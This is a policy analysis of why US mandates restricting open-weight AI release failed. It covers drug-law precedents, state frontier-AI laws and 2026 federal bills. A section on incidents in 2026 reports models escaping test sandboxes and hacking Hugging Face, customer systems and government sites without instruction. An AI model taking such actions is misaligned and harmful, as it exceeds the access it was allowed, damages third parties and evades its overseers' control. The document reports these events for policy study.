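American drug law fits this prediction fairly well. By 1937 most experts agreed that the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was obsolete, but the bill to replace it had been "languishing in Congress for five years", according to a history from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That autumn more than 100 people in 15 states died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a raspberry-flavoured liquid for streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the manufacturer's chemist had dissolved a useful drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, which the law did not require it to test.

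The FDA could seize the medicine only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't, so the label was false. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to act. The deaths sped up a bill that already existed and led Congress to add a section on the safety of new drugs. Congress passed it as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938.

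The 1962 reforms began with hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959 because he thought drug companies overcharged patients and misled them with extravagant advertising, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Meanwhile thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, was causing severe birth defects in other countries. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it for sale in the United States, but the company that wanted to sell it had already supplied it to more than 1,200 American doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 patients.

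In July 1962, Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide's effects to revive his bill, which he later said had been losing momentum, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. He reintroduced it with safety provisions the FDA had drafted, and both houses passed it unanimously that October. The final law omitted the price controls in his original bill, according to an FDA exhibit on the amendments. Congress also put off regulating medical devices to concentrate on drugs, and did not return to devices until 1976, according to MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation* (2023).

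Thalidomide was dangerous rather than useless, yet the amendments also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. A sponsor with a bill ready can apparently pass some provisions that the disaster did not call for. The case also shows that a near miss can be enough to prompt legislation. The FDA linked only 17 births in the United States to thalidomide, compared with more than 10,000 worldwide, and Americans were shocked largely by how close their own country had come to disaster.

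Other disasters have produced little law. DeLeo and colleagues cite school shootings, which get enormous attention but seldom change policy. They explain that on bitterly contested issues, each side rushes to promote its own account of the problem and its own solution. Open weights could easily become such an issue.

Legislators also sometimes act without a disaster. The European Union adopted binding rules for the largest AI models before any of them had caused a catastrophe, and both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins. The lack of a catastrophe can therefore explain why SB 1047 failed only if it mattered much more to the governor than to the legislators.

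### Did officials ask for proof of harm?

There is some evidence that they did. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a California-only approach to AI's national security risks "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He praised federal work to guard against "demonstrable risks" and contrasted SB 1047 with the bills on "specific, known risks" that he had just signed. The House Democrats who urged him to veto the bill had also contrasted demonstrable harms with hypothetical ones.

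But Newsom also wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe. He was asking for evidence, which can come from tests or near misses as well as from disasters. In practice, asking for evidence is hard to separate from waiting for a catastrophe, because the uplift studies available in 2024 were too small to settle whether AI models help attackers, and an actual attack would have been the clearest evidence.

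Federal officials at NTIA similarly declined to recommend restrictions because the evidence was insufficient, though they did not rule them out for later. The Trump administration went further, spending months dismissing concerns about AI and national security before the spring of 2026, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026).

A politician who dislikes a bill for other reasons can always ask for more evidence, so these statements do not prove that the lack of harm decided the outcome. Officials' actions after incidents began are better evidence of whether they meant what they said.

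### Misuse before 2026

People had used open models to do serious harm by the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but not the kind of harm the bill was meant to prevent. In July 2024 NTIA reported that people were using open models to create child sexual abuse imagery and nonconsensual sexual images of adults. Offenders could adapt an existing model instead of building one, and they did not have to get past the restrictions a hosted service can impose.

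The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet, classified nearly 3,000 AI-generated images as criminal in its first report on such material, in October 2023. The Decoder noted that offenders could make these images with unrestricted open-source software. By the following summer, offenders were sharing AI models made to depict more than 100 real victims, according to IWF's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a 'stark vision of the future'* (2024). In 2025 the charity assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse, and the number of videos it identified rose from 13 to 3,443 in a year, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

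These totals include images from any kind of model, and closed models have caused similar harm. NTIA pointed out that the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model. Still, the evidence that open models made this abuse easier is much stronger than the evidence that they made any other misuse easier.

There was little evidence on hacking. NTIA reported that Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login details. It also mentioned that hackers linked to foreign governments had used ChatGPT, a closed service, until OpenAI disrupted their operations. If skilled attackers chose a closed model when open ones were available, they did not need open weights.

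The abuse imagery did not lead to a structured access mandate, partly because offenders were using small models and the proposed mandates applied to the largest ones. People also learned of the harm mainly through rising annual counts, which, according to Birkland, attract attention more slowly than a sudden disaster does.

Documented harm did lead to a law in the United Kingdom. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent in April 2026, creates an offence covering AI models optimised to make child abuse imagery. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that such models were previously legal. As of August, the section creating the offence in England and Wales had not come into force. Parliament addressed the documented harm and left general-purpose open models alone, much as Congress had concentrated on drugs in 1962.

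### Mythos and the summer's break-ins

The first big change in Washington came before any reported attack. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that during safety testing it had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) and gone online to send an email. The escape did little damage, but officials learned from the announcement what such a model might do to computer networks if misused.

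Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump administration officials. They set up the voluntary review of new models and even considered compulsory licensing similar to FDA drug approval. The Commerce Department's June order against foreign access effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, a model of the same class, from everyone. In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan agreed to work with him and wrote that Mythos had motivated her.

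Officials therefore did not need a catastrophe to act. They responded to a demonstration of what could go wrong, which Birkland's definition allows for. They also lacked a suitable law. Bullock argues that the government had to improvise with export powers not designed for AI, and gave Anthropic no due process.

More serious incidents followed in the summer. In July OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped from a security test and hacked Hugging Face (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental one. They also got into customers' systems at other AI infrastructure services, according to *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (ThaiCERT, 2026). The unreleased model had escaped its sandboxes in earlier tests, but without breaking into another company.

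At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had hacked three outside organisations. *OpenAI, Now Anthropic* (McCann, 2026) dates the break-ins to April, so Anthropic missed them for months. The company suspended all its cybersecurity tests while it investigated. Meta disclosed a similar case, in which one of its models was supposed to attack a fictitious company but broke into a real one whose website used the same name. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that both companies blamed a contractor, Irregular, for leaving the tests connected to the internet. Irregular said it had fixed the problem and was developing new standards for such tests.

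In September The New York Times reported at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked or tried to hack government and university websites without being told to. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) notes that in one case the agent had only been asked to retrieve data. The reported harm in all these incidents was unauthorised access to computer systems, which is a crime when a person does it deliberately but is far less serious than the mass casualties or $500 million of damage that SB 1047 defined as critical harm.

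### What lawmakers wanted afterwards

In mid-September Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the testing bill they had introduced a year earlier. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and that industry-led testing was not enough (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Like Kefauver, they used the news to revive an existing bill. Representative Ted Lieu promoted another, which would require AI companies to build a "kill switch" into their systems.

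Solender attributes this activity both to the incidents and to public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, who the week before had described their companies' products as a threat to human existence.

A day after Solender's report, 20 advocacy groups wrote to the Senate, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047. They cited the summer's incidents and asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The letter does not mention open weights, so even these groups did not use the incidents to argue for restrictions on publishing them. They may have left the subject out to avoid a fight, and binding standards could still limit open release.

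In November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a bill that would require companies to report incidents and would give the government emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

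Attention did not quickly lead to legislation. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled in September that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November elections, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. In Kingdon's terms, legislators had a problem and several proposals, but those who controlled the agenda had not yet seen a reason to adopt one.

### Why the incidents pointed at laboratories

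Legislators' demands for outside auditors and compulsory incident reports followed closely from what had gone wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic already kept the weights of the models involved private, so a structured access mandate would have changed nothing. The failures happened during the companies' own tests, and some of the models had not been released in any form. Better isolation of the tests might have prevented the break-ins, and closer monitoring could have revealed them sooner. OpenAI's staff did not realise that their models had escaped until Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

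The incidents indirectly support restricting weights. If AISI's estimate of the lag holds, open models could have similar abilities within months. Anthropic could stop its tests when it found a problem, and the government could force it to withdraw Fable 5, but nobody could do either with a model that thousands of people had downloaded. This is a good argument, but it depends on a prediction about future models, whereas the case for audits rested on recent events.

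Opponents of restrictions also moved quickly. The companies behind the open-weights letter published it within days of OpenAI's admission. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a focusing event. Anyone who wanted to use the incident to argue against open weights had to explain why the attacking models were closed and the model Hugging Face used to investigate was open.

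### What kind of event would point at open weights?

A catastrophe would revive the case for a mandate only if it involved a downloaded model and the download made a difference. Suppose criminals removed the safeguards from an open model and used it to shut down hospitals across several states. If investigators found the modified weights on the criminals' computers, and could show that hosted models had refused to help or that a host would have cut the criminals off, the connection between the download and the attack would be hard to deny. The public would also soon learn that the developer could not withdraw the model. In 1937 the FDA and others recovered 234 of the 240 gallons of the elixir. No agency could recover a model's weights that way, which would be a powerful argument for checking the next model before its release.

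Investigators might not be able to establish those facts. A developer can keep records of what users ask a hosted model, but it has no such records when a criminal runs the model on their own machine. Attackers might also combine open and closed models, so that supporters of each kind could blame the other. Some attacks that used open models may therefore never be attributed to them in the debate.

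The model's origin would matter too. If the model were Chinese, Congress would be more likely to restrict Chinese models than to stop American companies from publishing their own. If someone had stolen the weights from an American laboratory, legislators would probably demand better security. The clearest case for a mandate would be an attack using weights that an American company had chosen to publish, especially if the company had already found the danger in its own tests.

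A near miss like thalidomide is less likely to have the same effect. Kelsey could keep the drug off the American market because the 1938 Act had given the FDA a chance to object before a company sold it. When the damage abroad became known, Americans could see what her refusal had spared them. No American official has comparable power to block the release of model weights, so no refusal could be proved right in the same way. Government testers could still warn that a published model was dangerous, but their results would be much easier to dispute than injuries to thousands of children.

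## Did voluntary practice and weaker laws take the mandates' place?

Most of the companies with the strongest models did not want to publish the weights, even though no law stopped them. Keeping the weights private let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access through hosted services and protect their technology from competitors. Legislators could therefore doubt that a structured access mandate was worth a political fight, and they could instead pass milder laws based on what the companies already did. A mandate would also have had to get through Congress, which passes few technology laws.

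### The commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights from theft. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the government could not penalise a company just for breaking one.

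The companies agreed that they should release weights intentionally and after considering the security risks, but they did not promise to keep weights private. Meta had published Llama 2 three days earlier and could sign without changing its plans.

The commitments did not satisfy people who wanted binding rules. Blumenthal and Hawley called for licences seven weeks later, and most of the other proposals came after that. In May 2024 companies went further at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish safety frameworks and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Honouring that promise might require a company to keep a dangerous model's weights private. But CSIS cites a tracker on which Anthropic scored a B-minus for keeping the Seoul promises and the other leading labs scored a C or worse.

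A mandate would mainly have bound Meta and the few others that published powerful weights, so its immediate benefit looked small. But relying on voluntary practice left companies free to change their minds, as OpenAI partly did when it released the weights of gpt-oss.

### What SB 53 requires

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom turned to experts including Fei-Fei Li, and they reported in June 2025. Wiener used their recommendations in SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, exactly a year after the veto.

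California's legislature based SB 53 on existing practice. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" publishing safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough.

SB 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. Smaller developers above the compute threshold need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Both groups must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them.

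The law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying, so publishing weights counts as deployment. An open-weight developer must publish the same reports as a company launching a hosted service, but does not need permission to release the model. The framework must explain how the company secures its "unreleased" weights, which leaves it free to publish them deliberately. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a company does not break the law merely because it cannot see what people do with downloaded copies.

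SB 53 could still restrict open release if a large developer stated in its framework that it would keep the weights of dangerous models private. Publishing those weights would then violate the law. But the developer could change the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore made voluntary structured access enforceable only while the developer kept that commitment in its framework.

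Few open-weight models are likely to face even the reporting duties. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three models exceeded 10^26 operations as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. California's legislators recognised this gap, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

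The bill had been stricter earlier in 2025. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups still opposed it or wanted further changes.

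### New York's ban on unsafe release

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) compared it with SB 53 and a Michigan bill and found that only the New York bill restricted deployment.

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not lawfully deploy a frontier model where this posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. As in California's bill, "deploy" included making a model available for modification and copying, so the ban covered published weights. The act imposed no shutdown duty, but was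 otherwise very similar to the restriction on release that Newsom had vetoed.

The bill gave open-weight developers one important defence. If someone else used a model to cause harm, the bill held the developer responsible only if that person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. A company could have argued that no particular attack was probable when it published the weights. The state might have replied that keeping the model on a hosted service would have prevented the attack. A company whose own tests had revealed a serious danger would have taken a considerable legal risk by publishing.

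Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. They did not restore the ban on unsafe deployment. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Hochul had agreed to remove it after industry lobbyists pressed her to.

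Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. New York therefore formally enacted a ban on unsafe release. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, around March 19, so the ban may have been in force for about a week, though legislators had already agreed to replace it.

The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) replaced the original provisions with rules that are close to California's and take effect in January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, confirms that the deployment ban is gone. New York requires faster incident reports than California, normally within 72 hours, and lets a state office add reporting rules. Large developers must also file a statement covering matters such as ownership and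 contact details before deploying a model in the state. Although this resembles a licence, the Act gives the office no power to reject the statement because a model is dangerous.

### Illinois adds audits

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in early July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws but also requires independent audits. If Illinois copied their definition of "deploy", publishing weights there requires disclosure but not approval. An auditor could check whether a company had kept any promise in its framework to withhold weights.

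| Text | Ban on unreasonably risky release | Compulsory outside audit | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as first passed | Yes | No | $10 million, then $30 million | March 2026, then replaced |
| California SB 53 | No | No | $1 million | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |

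The Illinois penalties and dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. If so, by 2026 companies that sold closed models were willing to accept outside audits, even though California's legislators had dropped an audit requirement a year earlier to satisfy opponents.

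### Why the modest bills passed

In an analysis that runs through June 2026, CSIS compared six state bills with European rules and voluntary frameworks. It found that the strongest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained a shutdown duty like SB 1047's.

The sample is small, and two of the six bills were still pending. The finding also needs a qualification, because legislators in both California and New York had voted for bans on unreasonably risky releases before governors stopped them. Voluntary practice had evidently not persuaded most legislators in either state that a ban was unnecessary.

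CSIS attributes the laws' similarity to "coevolution". The same companies, academics and advocacy groups took part in several of the debates, and companies adopted many of the practices that legislators later required. New York's findings on voluntary frameworks repeat California's almost word for word. Anthropic also published a model transparency framework in 2025 as a recommendation to legislators. Advocates adapted too, and two of SB 1047's three sponsors later sponsored SB 53.

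The weaker laws came after the SB 1047 veto, so they cannot have caused it. They better explain why no similar mandate survived afterwards. When the New York bill reached Hochul, California's law gave her an alternative, so she could weaken the bill without appearing to oppose AI regulation.

But lobbying played a part in Hochul's use of that alternative. Industry lobbyists asked for a specific provision to be removed, and she removed it. This is stronger evidence of influence than anything in Newsom's veto message, although she may also have wanted New York's rules to match California's. Legislators likewise weakened SB 53 through amendments to reduce opposition.

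Uncertainty about the risks also made disclosure attractive. Officials who do not know how dangerous a model is can reasonably require its developer to publish test results before they decide whether to restrict it. But SB 53 does not require developers to compare the risk of publishing a model's weights with the risk of hosting it, so their reports may reveal a dangerous capability without showing how much risk open release would add.

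The companies' voluntary frameworks gave legislators something specific to require. Without them, a disclosure law would have been harder to write and companies would have had more reason to resist it. Lobbying and weak evidence also shaped much of the laws' content, because they helped determine which existing practices became compulsory and which stronger rules legislators gave up.

### How few technology bills Congress passes

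A federal mandate faced obstacles that had little to do with open weights. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 of 100 votes, so 41 senators can block them. Neither party had 60 seats between 2023 and 2026, so a licensing law would have needed support from both. Senators can pass some budget measures by a simple majority, but the rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A ban on publishing weights would almost certainly have failed that test.

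Most bills never reach a Senate vote. Members introduced roughly 16,000 bills in the 2023–2024 Congress, and fewer than 300, or under 2 percent, became law. This understates how much Congress enacts, because leaders often fold smaller bills into larger ones. But technology bills have failed even with overwhelming support. A data privacy bill cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 and never reached the House floor. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by 91 to 3 in July 2024, far above the 60-vote threshold, and died in the House.

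Congress does sometimes regulate technology. In April 2024 it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act against nonconsensual sexual images, including AI-generated ones. The first law targeted a foreign adversary, and the second addressed harm to identifiable victims. Most structured access proposals had neither advantage, though a committee did approve the ENFORCE Act, which its sponsor presented as a measure against China.

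None of the mandates reached the Senate floor, so the 60-vote rule did not directly defeat them, though senators may have put less effort into them because they expected to fall short of 60 votes. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a disclosure law for frontier models either, so its failure to pass a stronger rule is weak evidence that members objected to restricting weights. The state record is more informative because states enacted the modest rules but not the bans on risky release.

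### The fight over preemption

From 2025, much of the federal debate concerned preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. That May, the House passed a ten-year halt to state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that negotiators cut the halt to five years before the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. The margin exaggerates senators' opposition, because the compromise had collapsed shortly before the vote and even Ted Cruz, the halt's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it.

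President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. His December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override burdensome state rules.

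Representatives Obernolte and Trahan offered a compromise in June 2026, the draft Great American AI Act, before Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have required regular outside audits and disclosures similar to those the states required, and for three years it would have blocked state laws that specifically regulated AI model development. Supporters of regulation would get federal safety rules, and companies would get relief from some state laws. Because the bargain started from existing state laws, it dealt with disclosure and audits rather than limits on publishing weights.

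The draft might have left room for a state structured access mandate. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would not have overridden laws on activities after deployment, including the distribution and use of AI systems. A ban on publishing weights restricts distribution rather than training. But publishing the weights may count as deployment rather than an activity after it, and a company could argue that a rule about release also affects development. Courts would probably have had to decide whether the draft overrode such a ban.

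Preemption took up time and political effort that Congress might have spent on other AI laws, but it does not explain the earlier failures. SB 1047, the ENFORCE Act and the Romney bill were all dead before the House passed its ten-year halt. Lobbying was also part of the preemption fight, since large technology companies had backed the halt. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he blamed federal inaction on politicians who were "captive to special interests", according to Capitol News Illinois. Congressional procedure favours a bill's opponents, because they need to stop it at only one stage. But it has also frustrated the industry, which by early December 2026 had still not persuaded Congress to override the states' AI laws.

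## What could bring such mandates back?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Federal officials had restricted who could use frontier models without Congress passing a structured access mandate.

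### The June directive

Export law can apply to people inside the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement by notifying a single company, without writing a rule for the whole industry.

The legal dispute was over whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer, but the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Since 2009 the department had advised cloud companies that providing computing capacity is a service, not an export. Officials could reply that some answers contain controlled technical information, but that would justify restricting only those answers, not every use of the model.

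Bullock called the result a "de facto licensing regime" that rested on legally doubtful powers. But he wrote that whether the order was wise depended on how serious the vulnerability that prompted it was, and people disagreed about that.

Earlier in June, Trump had signed a much less strict measure, Executive Order 14409. It invited companies to submit advanced models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. Bullock describes the testing as a voluntary programme under the National Security Agency (NSA). Less than two weeks after inviting companies to cooperate, the administration required one of them to get permission.

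Officials stayed involved in release decisions, which they had once left entirely to the companies. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a new bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach. A White House task force had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

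The directive is weak evidence that the government can control published weights. It worked because Anthropic could turn its models off. The export rules also already exclude published material, so they would not have covered published weights.

However, it shows why removing that exclusion would effectively ban open release. A developer that posts weights on a public website cannot check nationalities any better than Anthropic could.

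### What the FRONTIER Act would allow

Slater points out that safety proposals often assume one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. A useful test of the bills and drafts of 2026 is therefore whether a developer could obey them and still publish its weights.

Representative Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*), on July 23. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

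Under the U.S. House text, making a model available for modification or copying counts as deployment. Before or when deploying any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, its developer would have to publish a report on it that includes the results of any risk assessments. A company that first offered a model through an API and later released the weights would normally need a second report.

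An open-weight developer could do all of this. The largest companies, those with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would face the harder requirement of hiring a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their precautions were adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Open release would have a reasonable chance of passing this test, because the evaluators could count its benefits for research and competition.

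Another of the bill's definitions is less helpful to open-weight developers. It excludes risk from information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if the source is not a foundation model, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's open model gives the same one. Like the Romney bill's baseline, this would guard against a gradual build-up of risk but could count against a model that added very little risk.

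The emergency powers in the July text come closest to a structured access mandate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and could limit the restriction to "particular means or channels of access". The Secretary could therefore let a company keep offering a model through its API but forbid it to release the weights. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding each time.

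The word "imminent" is less restrictive than it sounds, because the risk has to be present or impending but the harm does not. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A planned release of weights could arguably qualify even if nobody expected an attack for months.

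Timing is the main weakness of these powers. A developer could publish its report and its weights at the same time, so officials might not learn of a release until it was too late to stop it. Evaluators might warn them earlier, but only about the largest companies.

After publication, an order would cover fine-tuned and merged versions of the model as well as the original. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. People who had downloaded the weights independently could keep using them. The order might bind a hosting site that kept distributing the files after receiving notice, though the site could deny acting in concert with the developer.

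Representative Trahan released a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised version would also let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Open-weight developers would therefore have no fixed standard to meet, but they would also be less certain which models officials might block.

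### Bills that would require access or permission

Senator Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, which he announced on July 21, would be easier for an open-weight developer to comply with. King & Spalding explain that developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then share guidance, but the developer could publish the weights after the 21 days without following that guidance or waiting for the NSA to finish its tests.

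The bill would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" seriously dangerous capabilities, so a developer releasing open weights could not avoid the rule by adding safeguards that users can remove. A company that denied the NSA access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the agency's guidance. The company could stop the fine on a hosted model by withdrawing it, but it could not withdraw published weights, so it would have to get the guidance.

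A House "kill switch" bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, July 2026). For models whose weights are already public, the bill has the same defect as SB 1047's original shutdown duty.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a bill, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court.

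The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether the duty would extend to versions that others had modified. If it did, a developer might have to show that its model was safe even without its safeguards. The bill would apply only to the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them. It therefore might not cover most open-weight releases.

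The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn would have made it difficult to stop the publication of model weights, though critics had accused the company that July of wanting to ban open weights. *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the government could block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. But the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, as *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains.

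The court would decide without deferring to the department or outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Open-weight developers could have argued in their defence that blocking a model would harm everyone who lost access. A developer could also publish the model before the court reached a decision.

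Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft bill was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

In November Amodei published his own plan, which included outside testing and a government power to block risky training. That power would take effect before a developer chose how to release a model, so it would apply equally to open and closed developers.

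### Would the SAFE AI Act license publication?

The strictest proposals came at the end of the year. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19. According to Targeted News Service, the full discussion draft followed on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

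Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR Act would rely on independent evaluators instead, but developers would need approval before every release of an advanced model.

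Opponents can fairly object that both bills would license publication if they count the release of weights as deployment, as most recent bills do. Officials would have to approve, or at least not object, before a developer could post the weights online. The sponsors could answer that a developer would also have to pass the tests before selling access to a closed model, so the bills do not single out publication. The effect on open models would depend on whether the standards required control over users or only tested what a modified model could do.

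The SAFE AI Act's liability rules might discourage open release even where the standards allowed it. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. If the rules covered copies of a model on other people's machines, a cautious company might keep its weights private to limit its liability.

Most of the bill would not take effect until 18 months after enactment, though the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If it became law in January 2027, developers would have until about July 2028 to meet the standards.

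| Proposal | Main duty before publishing weights | Could officials stop publication? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Publish a report, at the latest on the day of release | Yes, with a temporary emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Evaluation through independent organisations | Yes, but without binding safety standards |
| Warner's bill | Give the NSA the weights 21 days earlier | No |
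| Senate duty-of-care draft | Design the model to prevent catastrophic risks | Yes, subject to a court challenge |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Assessment by an outside evaluator | Only if a court agreed |
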